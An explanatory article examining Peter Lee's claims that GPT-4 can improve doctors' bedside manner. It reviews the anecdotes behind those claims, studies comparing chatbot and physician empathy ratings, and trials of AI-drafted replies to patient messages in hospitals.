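# Peter Lee on GPT-4, empathy and the doctor-patient relationship

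## What Lee and his co-authors claimed, and the conversations behind it

In 2023 Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane argued in *The AI Revolution in Medicine* that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that March, would change most of what doctors, nurses and patients do. Much of the book concerns diagnosis, records and research. Lee also claimed, though he had not expected to, that a text-generating program could improve doctors' bedside manner, meaning how they speak to patients and behave towards them.

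Lee is a computer scientist, not a physician. He once headed Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department, and he was Microsoft's corporate vice president for research and incubations when the book appeared. Kohane is a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, and Goldberg is a medical journalist. Speaking at Harvard's Countway Library in spring 2023, Lee said that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought him into the secret project at the end of summer 2022. The system was then codenamed Davinci3. Both companies wanted him to work out what it might mean for health care, and he used it daily for more than six months before its public release.

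Lee's employer, Microsoft, stood to gain financially if hospitals believed his observations, though that doesn't make them false. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and in 2021 it bought Nuance Communications, whose software turns consultations into draft clinical notes. Lee discloses the purchase in the book and calls clinical paperwork a business opportunity for the company. In a March 2023 podcast from Microsoft Research (2023), he described back-office functions as "bread and butter for Microsoft's businesses", and GeekWire reported the same month that Nuance was already building GPT-4 into a note-taking product. Lee and his co-authors state that neither Microsoft, OpenAI nor Harvard Medical School had editorial control. Lee told the Harvard audience that Microsoft's publicity staff hated the project and that he had worried readers would see the book as a sales pitch.

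### Empathy, and four claims about it

Empathy, as most people use the word, has three parts: understanding what another person feels, sharing or caring about that feeling, and showing it. These don't always occur together. A shy doctor may understand and care but show nothing, and a con artist may understand and show concern without caring. Psychologists call the understanding part cognitive empathy, and Nonzero's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy* credits the chatbot with something like it, though it puts "understand" in scare quotes. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says in the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026) that behind the screen "there's no one who cares about you".

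Rated empathy is the score readers give a text for how empathetic it seems, so it measures only the empathy the text conveys, whatever its author felt. Lee's phrasing can obscure this distinction. When he writes of GPT-4 that "it can feel empathetic", he is describing its effect on him, but readers could easily think he means that GPT-4 itself feels empathy.

His statements on the subject contain four claims, and evidence for one does little for the others:

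- GPT-4 can coach a clinician on what to say. Lee writes in his first chapter that it helps with "the most human task a doctor faces: how to talk with a patient".
- It can write warmer text for patients than busy clinicians do. He made this case most fully in an interview, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2023).
- By taking over paperwork, it can free clinicians to be "truly present, empathetic, and able to make eye contact", as he puts it in his second chapter.
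- Its conduct can prompt people to be more caring. Lee closes his first chapter by saying he had never imagined that AI would teach human beings empathy.

### Coaching: Sarah and Meg

Lee gave GPT-4 a problem from the US Medical Licensing Examination about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine, a week after a sore throat. GPT-4 chose the right laboratory test and named the likely disease, acute poststreptococcal glomerulonephritis, a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection. Lee then asked what the girl might be thinking and feeling. GPT-4 cautioned that nobody could know this exactly, then listed plausible worries about her symptoms and their cause, physical discomfort, and missing more school. Lee named the girl Sarah and asked what her doctor should say to her. GPT-4 wrote a short speech that explained the illness and reassured her: "It's nothing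 you did wrong, and it's not contagious." It added that the doctor should explain the treatment and invite questions.

It is a decent speech. A frightened child may need to hear the line about blame, which a hurried doctor would tend to leave out. But the speech opens by giving a 12-year-old the full name of the disease. Lee doesn't report any clinician's opinion of it, and no patient heard it, because Sarah was hypothetical.

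Meg is a patient in a transcript from a public dataset of medical conversations. She is a 20-year-old student with anorexia who takes 21 credits, runs nine miles a day and came only to placate her mother. The doctor is brisk. When Meg asks to see her weight and says she is fat, the doctor goes on to listen to her heart and lungs, then tells her she is very ill. Lee asked GPT-4 to assess the doctor's performance. The critique praised the information-gathering and suggested three improvements, with sample wording for each: acknowledge how busy Meg is with school and training, ask open-ended questions about how she sees her eating and exercise, and explain the danger to her heart and bones. GPT-4 also drafted an after-visit email that repeats the warnings and calls her "strong and capable". Lee took the critique as a sign that AI could help clinicians "muster even more empathy and humanity".

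The suggestions are sensible, but GPT-4's critique, as the book prints it, leaves out an exchange about suicide. In the transcript, the doctor asks Meg whether she is feeling suicidal. She answers that she is busy and not concerned about happiness, and the doctor never comes back to the question. Worse, GPT-4's medical note on the visit records her as "not suicidal", which she did not say, and Lee says the note is fine.

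Lee does catch a different error. Davinci3's note, based on the same transcript, gave Meg a body mass index of 14.8, although the transcript never mentions her weight. Lee asked a separate GPT-4 session to list anything in the note that the transcript did not support. It listed the index and two other points, but not the line that Meg "denies feeling suicidal". Lee and his co-authors say they often shortened GPT-4's responses, so the full outputs may have contained more. In the printed versions, GPT-4's coaching improved the doctor's tone but missed the moment when Meg most needed another question.

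### Greg Moore's friend

Lee writes that this kind of help can matter most when a patient is truly desperate. Greg Moore faced a real case of this kind when a friend with advanced cancer wanted advice about her treatment and her future. He put her questions to ChatGPT. Moore, who had practiced radiology and neurology, led health and life sciences at Microsoft until shortly before June 2023, when Gina Kolata told his story in the New York Times (reprinted in Jordan News).

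The answers gave Moore words for telling his friend that little could be done, among them "I wish there were more and better treatments". When she asked whether she would be able to attend an event in two years, the suggested reply praised her optimism but added, "I do not want to give you any false promises or expectations". Late in the exchange, Moore typed that she would be devastated and that he did not know how to help her. The response suggested ways of handling his own grief and stress, called him a great friend and a great physician, and ended with "I admire you and I care about you."

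Lee seems to have told the same story to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. He does not name the colleague, but he calls Moore a colleague in the book, and the outline matches. In both versions, a doctor had a friend with late-stage cancer (pancreatic, in Lee's version), a specialist wanted him to talk to her, and the system ended by asking how he was. But in Lee's account, the colleague simply thanked the system for its advice, and it answered, "You're welcome, but what about you?" Lee also says the system was GPT-4, while Kolata says it was ChatGPT.

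Neither label is reliable. Kolata's article twice switches from GPT-4 to "ChatGPT" while describing what looks like the same doctor's use of one system. In the same interview, Lee says that the study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* used GPT-4, but it tested the weaker GPT-3.5. The system in Moore's exchange writes effusively in the first person, more like the Davinci3 transcripts in the book than those from the released GPT-4, which tend to open with a reminder that a language model has no feelings. As a Microsoft executive, Moore could well have had the early version, but that is a guess.

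Moore was delighted. He said he had never had a coach like it and began telling his doctor friends. His reaction is decent evidence that the system can give an experienced physician words he finds useful in a hard conversation, but it doesn't show how the friend would respond to them. Prakash (2023) noted in *Doctors are using ChatGPT to improve their awkward bedside manner* that it was unclear whether Moore ever passed the words on to her.

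### Warmer text, and time to be present

The claim about GPT-4's writing began with reports from clinicians. Lee told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, doctors and nurses started emailing his laboratories to say that they were using it for after-visit summaries and that patients liked them. He said people comparing GPT-4's notes with doctors' own found GPT-4's more "human", but immediately added, "Now, of course, we know they're not more human." He attributes the difference to workload, because an overburdened clinician has to rush through messages, whereas GPT-4 can add congratulations on a new grandchild. He repeated the point at a conference that December, where, according to Fierce Healthcare's *It can be life or death* (2023), he spoke of a machine's "tireless ability" to add personal touches.

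This modest theory is probably a good part of the explanation. If it is right, the machine does better than tired doctors, but a doctor with ten spare minutes might do as well.

Kolata's article describes one instance in detail. Michael Pignone, who chairs internal medicine at the University of Texas at Austin, asked his team for a script for talking compassionately with patients who drank too much and had not responded to behavioral treatment. A week later nobody had written it. ChatGPT produced talking points at once. Social workers who knew the patients then asked for simpler language and a Spanish translation. In the version that ChatGPT rewrote at a fifth-grade reading level, patients first hear that they are not alone. The team had only just begun to use the script, so there were no patient results to report yet.

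The claim about time has less to do with language and more to do with Microsoft's products. Easing documentation was the application Lee thought about most, he told GeekWire. In the book he puts paperwork at over 49 percent of the working day for many doctors and nurses, and describes "pajama time", the hours they spend finishing notes at home before bed. (He also prints a list of supporting statistics that GPT-4 wrote, with footnotes that he added himself. GPT-4 credits one figure on nurses to a 2019 study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, and Lee's footnote points to a paper in a different journal.)

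The argument holds only if the software saves time and clinicians are free to spend that time on patients. David Shaywitz, the physician who moderated the Harvard event, identified the second condition as the weak point, saying that hospitals will "just make people see more patients". Lee and Kohane replied by discussing connected medical data and second opinions for doctors, but did not address who would control the time saved. Lee, Kohane and Goldberg returned to the subject in 2025, in the last episode of a Microsoft Research podcast series. Lee agreed that the last thing a doctor wants is a tool for seeing yet more patients, and Kohane acknowledged that this could happen. Goldberg said she knew of no indication yet that AI was making physicians more efficient. Lee also conceded that the book had been "fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, with little attention to the health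 system around them.

### Davinci3 and Kohane's mother

The most personal of the four claims comes from an experiment in the fall of 2022. Kohane had written an article about managing his 90-year-old mother's heart failure with an internet-connected scale and a simple algorithm. Lee, who was struggling to care for his elderly father from a distance, wondered whether an AI could keep his father company by playing the part of Lee. He gave Davinci3 the article and proposed that it play Kohane, so that Kohane's mother could talk to it as if it were her son.

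Davinci3 called this "a very risky and ethically questionable idea". It warned that the mother might say something that needed her real son's attention, or discover the deception and feel betrayed, and that Kohane might resent the impersonation. It offered to remind the two to call each other instead. Lee continued anyway, playing the mother, and Davinci3 played her son, who was attentive and rather too obliging. When the mother asked for orange juice and mentioned that her doctors did not want her to have it, he promised to bring some. Afterwards Lee said he was impressed. Davinci3 still objected, and ended its reply with, "I think that Zak and his mother deserve better than that."

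Lee writes that this "made me a better person". It made him stop and think about how irreplaceable he was in his father's care, moved him to spend more time with his father, and "possibly made me a better son".

There is no reason to doubt this, since people can feel ashamed at what they read even if a machine without feelings wrote it. But the behavior did not last. When Lee put the request to the released GPT-4, it agreed to play Kohane and politely warned that nobody should mistake it for the real man. At Harvard he said that the older system's readiness to argue and scold had been "beaten out of" it, which saddened him, though he thought the result safer and more correct for medicine. So his main evidence for this claim concerns a version that the public never had. When Lee retold the story in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* in 2025, he attributed the scolding to GPT-4 and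 left out that the system had then done as he asked.

By the end of 2023 Lee had broadened the idea into what he called "reverse prompting". Fierce Healthcare reported his explanation that just as a person prompts a machine for a response, the machine can prompt one from the person, so clinicians might learn from it to see things from someone else's point of view. The question Moore received about how he was coping would be an example. Another came from Lee's own family. During his father's last illness, he and his two sisters squabbled over how to use a 15-minute call with a specialist, and asking GPT-4 to suggest the questions "brought the temperature down". These accounts describe how people felt soon afterwards, and nobody in them measured whether anyone behaved differently a month later.

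### Lee's reservations

Lee spends his third chapter on whether GPT-4 understands what it reads and writes. Shaywitz (2023), in *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*, thought him "especially preoccupied" with the question. The tests closest to empathy come from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and both return. GPT-4 answered that John would expect the cat to be in the basket, Mark would expect it to be in the box, and the cat would think both men very rude. Lee concludes that such tests "fail to prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding", which is a much weaker claim than saying that it understands. The tests also cover only the ability to work out what others believe, not caring about them.

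Lee is similarly divided about treating the system as a person. He warns of "real dangers in anthropomorphizing AI", especially in health care, but elsewhere in the book describes using GPT-4 as "nurturing a relationship". In the Microsoft Research podcast, he compared the tendency to an optical illusion, in that people know these systems are not sentient but cannot help feeling that they are. If so, Lee's and Moore's own accounts are subject to the same illusion, including Moore's statement that a program "started caring about me".

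To avoid flattering GPT-4, Lee and his co-authors relied mostly on its first response to each prompt instead of picking the best of several, but they still chose which conversations to print. The doctors Kolata interviewed were also a selected group. Moore and others told her that colleagues who use a chatbot to sound more empathetic often hesitate to admit it, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be pleased with the results. Stories collected this way can show that a system is capable of writing a kind, well-judged paragraph, but not how often it does or whether patients are better off for it.

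Lee said in March 2023 that it "still has to be proven" whether GPT-4 would make the difference in health care. Asked about doctors who use a chatbot to find compassionate words, he told Kolata that "as a patient, I'd personally feel a little weird about it". Kohane warned in the same article against mistaking a good bedside manner for good medical advice.

Lee writes that people will always need to review what GPT-4 produces, and Shaywitz quotes Kohane's view that nobody should use it in medical settings "without direct human supervision". Lee later advised clinicians to do their own work first and use the AI as a second set of eyes. That suits diagnosis, but clinicians who wrote letters to patients this way would still get the coaching and lose most of the time savings. Review is also harder than it sounds. Lee was looking for invented facts when he read GPT-4's note on Meg, and he still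 let "not suicidal" through.

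## Did the chatbot really show more empathy than doctors?

Lee's stories have no comparison group, but the study he often cites does. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues asked clinicians to score ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to the same 195 medical questions. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the results in April 2023, the month after GPT-4's release.

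### The 195 questions

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of self-described physicians. Privacy law kept the researchers from giving ChatGPT real clinic messages, so they used public ones. They randomly selected exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had replied. On December 22 and 23, they pasted the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session and saved the answer. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

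Five clinicians rated the replies, with three assigned to each exchange. They saw the question and both replies in random order, after the researchers had removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each rater said which reply was better, then scored both for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The empathy scale ran from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic), and the researchers averaged the three scores.

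The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations. Its mean empathy score was 3.65, between "moderately empathetic" and "empathetic". The physicians' mean was 2.15, just above "slightly empathetic". The chatbot also scored higher on quality, 4.13 to 3.26.

The study's most quotable finding is that the chatbot's replies were rated empathetic 9.8 times as often as the physicians'. Of the chatbot's replies, 88 (45.1 percent) averaged 4 or more, the score for "empathetic", compared with nine (4.6 percent) of the physicians'. The ratio depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, the shares are 85.1 and 19.5 percent, and the ratio drops to 4.4. The ratio of the mean scores is only 1.7. So the chatbot did not show ten times as much empathy as the physicians, and more than half of its replies averaged below "empathetic".

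One exchange shows what the raters were comparing. Someone whose eye was dry and irritated after a bleach splash asked about the risk of going blind. The physician answered in fewer than 30 words, saying "Sounds like you will be fine", advising flushing the eye after any chemical splash, and giving the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT wrote more than 200 words. It began, "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye", explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that would need urgent attention, suggested artificial tears, and ended by saying blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply. They gave it 4.67 for empathy and the physician's reply 2.33.

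Only one sentence of ChatGPT's reply expresses sympathy, and nearly all the rest is first aid. The physician addressed the fear of blindness immediately, while ChatGPT left it to the last paragraph. Thoroughness probably contributed a good deal to the high score, because a long, careful answer gives the impression that someone took trouble over it.

### Raters, length and unpaid doctors

All five raters co-wrote the paper, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them. Blinding was supposed to prevent that, but it may not have worked. Christopher Longhurst, a co-author and senior executive at UC San Diego Health, discussed the study with Lee in a 2025 Microsoft podcast, *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*. He described himself as one of the "putatively blinded" reviewers and said it was "really obvious" which replies were the chatbot's, because they ran to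 three or four paragraphs and the doctors' to three or four sentences. The paper's list of raters does not include his initials, so his part in the scoring is unclear, but the listed raters could see the same difference in length.

No patients rated the responses, and the researchers had not piloted or validated their scales. The raters considered accuracy only as part of quality, so they could have mistaken a fluent error for good information.

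Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for the result. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. When the researchers looked only at physician replies longer than the median, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4 percent. Against the longest quarter of physician replies, it fell to 62.0 percent (margin of error 54.0 to 69.3), so the chatbot was still preferred. However, a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. Many of the "long" physician replies were probably still much shorter than the chatbot replies they were compared with, so the check cannot show which would be preferred at equal length.

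The choice of physicians weakens the comparison more than the rating scales do. They were volunteers answering strangers, with no medical record and no expectation of hearing from the person again. A quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer, which is reasonable for a volunteer telling someone whether to go to the emergency room. A patient's own doctor knows the history, has often discussed the worry in person, and is accountable for the advice. Patients also write to their doctors about test results, refills and prognosis, which the forum questions did not represent. In the study, ChatGPT wrote warmer text than busy volunteers on Reddit, but this is weak evidence about bedside manner.

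Longhurst read the paper in much the same way. He told the Microsoft podcast that he would "take my doctors any day" over the chatbot if they had an hour to look things up and write a thoughtful reply. He saw in the paper a way to save time. In the paper itself, he and his co-authors proposed only that chatbots might draft messages for clinicians to edit, and they called for randomized trials. The publicity was less restrained. Ayers said that AI "won in a landslide", according to HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence is coming to a medical practice near you*, though he added that it would not replace physicians. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* later listed some of the headlines, including "ChatGPT Rated as Better Than Real Doctors for Empathy, Advice".

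### Lee's version of the study

Lee told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that the study found GPT-4 "about as correct as a human doctor's answers", and that "by a factor of almost 10 to one" raters deemed its answers more empathetic. He named the wrong model, and the study didn't measure correctness. Its closest measure was the quality score, on which the chatbot was well ahead. The "10 to one" is clearly the 9.8, but Lee's wording suggests that the chatbot seemed more empathetic in ten exchanges for every one in which the doctor did. The paper's actual tally was of overall preference, and it favored the chatbot by less than four to one.

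Fierce Healthcare reported that in his talk that December, Lee cited a recent study in which patients ranked their communication with AI as more empathetic than talking to physicians. If he meant the Ayers study, patients did not do the ranking. But this is the reporter's paraphrase and it does not name the study, so the mistake may not be Lee's.

Others have made the same two errors. Medical Economics' *Is AI better than doctors at answering patients' questions?* credited the replies to GPT-4, and a journal article on fainting, *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, says patients preferred the chatbot nearly 80 percent of the time. Both errors make the study sound more relevant to current practice than it was, the first by naming a more advanced model and the second by presenting patients as the judges.

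### Cancer questions at similar length

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, fixed two of the weaknesses. They gave 200 cancer questions from the same Reddit forum to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and told the chatbots to stay within 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. They also had the raters score medical accuracy separately.

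GPT-4's responses averaged 140 words, close to the physicians' 125, and still scored 3.28 for empathy against the physicians' 2.43. GPT-3.5 scored 3.17 at 136 words. Claude scored highest, at 3.62, but it exceeded the word limit, averaging 198 words, so some of its advantage over the other two models may be due to length. The raters judged GPT-4 and Claude modestly more accurate than the physicians, while GPT-3.5's small lead in accuracy could have been due to chance.

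These results count against the idea that the chatbot scores higher only because it writes more. The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians was 0.85 points, though, well below the 1.50 that Ayers and colleagues found. Only the average length was matched, so the two replies in a pair could still differ in length. The other weaknesses also remained, since the physicians were again forum volunteers, the six raters had again co-written the paper, and none of the raters were patients.

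### Fifteen studies, and two exceptions

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with clinicians. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians. They could combine the data from 13 studies, all of ChatGPT, and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favor. They equate this to roughly two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73 percent chance that ChatGPT's reply would seem more empathetic than a clinician's.

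The results behind that average varied widely, and chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies. The Ayers study had the second-largest effect of the 13, at 1.91 standard deviations. At the other end, a study comparing ChatGPT with neurologists found a difference of only 0.15. It was the only one of the 15 to use a validated empathy questionnaire, on which ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The pooled result for GPT-3.5 alone was not statistically significant, whereas GPT-4 led in all nine of its studies, though not always by a significant margin.

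Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathetic than GPT-3.5's, and lay readers leaned the same way. The difference was about one standard deviation across all raters. The other study used Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, and counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in live chats. The clinicians used more of these phrases in total, but the model used more phrases of compassion. According to the study, nobody had prompted the model to sound empathetic.

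The setting seems more likely than the specialty to explain why doctors did better in dermatology. Howcroft and colleagues note that clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the GPT-3.5 dermatology study, in which the doctors scored higher on empathy. In the other, on messages to internal medicine practices, GPT-4 led by 0.48 standard deviations, about half the average lead. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but both suggest that forum comparisons exaggerate the chatbot's advantage.

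Raters in all 15 studies judged written words. In the study closest to a spoken consultation, patients at a Chinese hospital's outpatient reception talked to a nurse-supervised version of GPT-3.5, and software turned its text into speech, but the raters read transcripts. The empathy ratings therefore don't reflect tone of voice, silence or a hand on the arm, which make up much of what people mean by bedside manner.

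A newer review gives a similar average but adds little independent support. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* and found an advantage of 1.02 standard deviations for AI. Their ten included studies overlap with those in the earlier review, and both reviews include the Ayers study. They also mislabel the Ayers study's 9.8 as an odds ratio; the odds ratio for 88 replies against nine is about 17.

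### When patients do the rating

None of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed asked patients to rate replies to their own questions. A few instead asked other people with the same disease to rate the replies, and the results were mixed. Lupus patients who read the replies in English rated GPT-4's 1.32 points out of ten higher than rheumatologists'. Among those who read them in Chinese, the difference was 0.18, which could have been due to chance.

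The largest test with lay readers reused the original Reddit material. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) took 65 of the 195 exchanges and recruited 1,454 American adults online. Each read one question and one reply and imagined being the person who had asked. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, and ChatGPT led regardless of which author readers had been told to expect. This replicated the original result without any co-authors among the raters, but the gap was 0.65 points, less than half the original 1.50. Lay people may be less impressed than clinicians by this kind of writing. The study design could also explain the smaller gap, since the original raters saw a terse reply and a full one side by side, and these readers saw only one.

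Ruben and colleagues also had 11 trained students code the replies without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT's contained more validation of feelings, more reassurance and more signs of attention to what the person had written. The widest gap was in how rushed the writer seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT 1.11. That fits Lee's view that the machine's advantage comes from having time. One physician did take the time when answering a 28-year-old who feared having an untreated narrowing of the aorta and had read that people with it die at 35. "YOU are not a statistic", the physician wrote, and explained why the figure probably didn't apply. ChatGPT defined the condition and recommended trusting the healthcare team.

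The results were less favorable to the chatbot when researchers used real medical messages. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 records of written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. They gave GPT-4 the patients' messages from each consultation, then had three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rate GPT-4's answers and the original doctors' answers.

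The oncologists and the patient panel disagreed about empathy. When patients had wanted an explanation of symptoms or test results, the oncologists rated 76 percent of GPT-4's answers "great" or "excellent" for empathy, compared with 6 percent of the doctors'. The patient panel gave those ratings to 57 percent of GPT-4's answers and 62 percent of the doctors'. When patients had wanted help with a treatment decision, the oncologists still favored GPT-4, but the patient panel gave those ratings to 17 percent of GPT-4's answers and 70 percent of the doctors'.

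Bai and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's long, comprehensive answers impressed the oncologists and confused the patients. Missing information probably hurt GPT-4 too. Some patients already knew their doctor and left out their treatment history, so when one mentioned nausea, the doctor would think of chemotherapy while GPT-4 might suggest a change of diet. Advice like that can seem uncaring even when it is phrased kindly. GPT-4 also made mistakes in 7.6 percent of its explanatory answers, compared with 4.9 percent of the doctors'. Lee's "about as correct" would be a generous but recognizable description of this study.

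The panel was small, each member had to assess more than 400 consultations, and the messages they read were other people's. Even so, this is the best evidence so far on how patients compare a chatbot with doctors who have real responsibility for the person writing, and it points the opposite way from the Reddit studies. At the least, it shows that clinicians' ratings of empathy are a poor substitute for patients' ratings.

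### When doctors are asked for empathy

Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Longhurst's bet on his doctors in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They wrote three fictional cases of patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions from the patients or their families. Experienced intensive care doctors in Sapporo, who were told to be clear and empathetic, answered the questions. GPT-5, the newest model in any of these comparisons, answered the same questions with a prompt that also asked for empathy. A second group of doctors revised GPT-5's drafts. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 lay people then rated all the answers without knowing how each was produced.

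GPT-5 had no clear advantage over the doctors. Physician and nurse raters gave both a median empathy score of 3.2. Lay raters gave GPT-5 3.3 and the doctors 3.0. That difference was not significant in the main analysis, though a secondary analysis found a small lead for GPT-5. This time the doctors wrote more than GPT-5, with a median of 336 Japanese characters compared with 234. Unlike the Reddit volunteers, these doctors knew that empathy was part of the task, and that seems to have been enough to close most of the gap.

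The drafts that doctors had revised did best by a wide margin, scoring 4.3 with the health professionals and 4.1 with the lay raters. They were also the longest, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The study cannot show how much GPT-5 contributed, because Kokita and colleagues had no group in which one doctor revised another doctor's draft, and any text may improve when a second person works on it. They also did not record how long the revising took, which matters to a doctor with a full inbox.

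## What happened when clinicians used AI with real patients

Hospitals began trying AI-drafted replies on real patients in 2023, within months of the book's publication. They had good reason to want help, because answering patients' messages is usually unpaid work and doctors do much of it in the evening. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153 percent more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose, so the messages probably weren't replacing them.

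Christopher Longhurst, who co-authored the Ayers study and had bet on his own doctors, helped bring the drafts into use at UC San Diego Health. He said on Lee's Microsoft podcast in March 2025 that he had called Epic, which makes the hospital's record software, around December 2022 to share the study's unpublished results. Epic's Sumit Rana told him the company was already working with Lee's team to build GPT into its product. UC San Diego became one of the first two sites in the country to use it.

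When a patient writes through the hospital's online portal, the software passes the message to the model with parts of the patient's record, such as medications and past surgery. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version at Stanford. GPT-3.5 sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), and GPT-4 drafted a reply using a prompt for that category, along with the message and the last clinic note. At UC San Diego the draft usually appeared in under a minute. The clinician could then open the draft for editing or start a blank reply. No button sent the draft directly, but a clinician could open it and send it unchanged. If the clinician used the draft, the software added a line telling the patient that part of the message was automatic.

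### Little time saved

Longhurst had expected the drafts to save time. "I was wrong," he told Lee. His evidence was *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a study on which he was the senior author. In it, 52 primary care physicians volunteered to try the drafts in summer 2023. The researchers randomly chose 25 to start immediately and 27 to start three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered.

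Across 10,679 replies, access to the drafts increased the time physicians, who now had two texts to read, spent reading before they began to answer by 21.8 percent (margin of error 5.2 to 41.0). Writing time fell by 5.9 percent, which could have been chance. The changes per message were small. In the group that started first, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31.

Replies also became 17.9 percent longer. Longhurst told Lee they were "two to three times longer", but the paper doesn't support that. The 17.9 percent figure covers all replies by physicians with access to the drafts, including replies that didn't use them, so replies built on drafts may have grown by more. But even the largest rise in any group's median length was 42 percent, from 214 characters to 304.

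At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks and compared the results with the same clinicians' previous five weeks. They found no significant change in time either. On average, clinicians used the AI draft for 20 percent of the replies that had one. Primary care pharmacists used it for 44 percent, while physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care used it for 15 percent.

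Even so, among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Longhurst counts this as a clear advantage. The drafts probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the average clinician in the study used fewer than nine of them in five weeks. Perhaps a draft helps even when the clinician discards it, by suggesting what to cover. But the study had no control group, and fewer than half the clinicians completed both surveys, so enthusiasm for a new tool could have produced the same result.

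Later studies have found similar rates of use and, at best, small gains in speed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the records of 75 staff at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts and answered messages 6.76 percent sooner. However, the software also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look through.

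Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarizes a newer study in which turnaround became slower after clinicians adopted the AI drafting tool, even though replies that used a draft went out faster. After-hours work didn't fall. Clinicians may use drafts for the easiest messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports on work by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that physicians spent the most editing time per message when they corrected the draft's clinical interpretation. Corrections to scheduling took the most time in total because they were so common.

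### The Dartmouth estimate

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warned that physicians may spend longer fixing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The paper behind the announcement, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time any physicians. Dartmouth describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the health system did not allow the models to be used on live messages. The researchers took 146,000 past exchanges, trained models on nearly all of them, and compared the models' drafts with several hundred replies that clinicians had written.

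Seegmiller and colleagues scored each draft on precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft contained. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing what good replies contain, averaged 0.20 for precision and 0.43 for recall. A clinician would have had to delete about four-fifths of a typical draft and still write more than half of the reply. The model's overall score was 0.26, which they interpret as a 26 percent reduction in editing.

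The best AI draft suited a clinician about as well as a colleague's reply would have. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, so much of the mismatch comes from clinicians wanting to say different things. The study gives a reason to doubt large time savings, but it isn't evidence that drafts slow clinicians down. Seegmiller and colleagues cite several live evaluations that found minimal savings, including *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), from a university hospital in Groningen.

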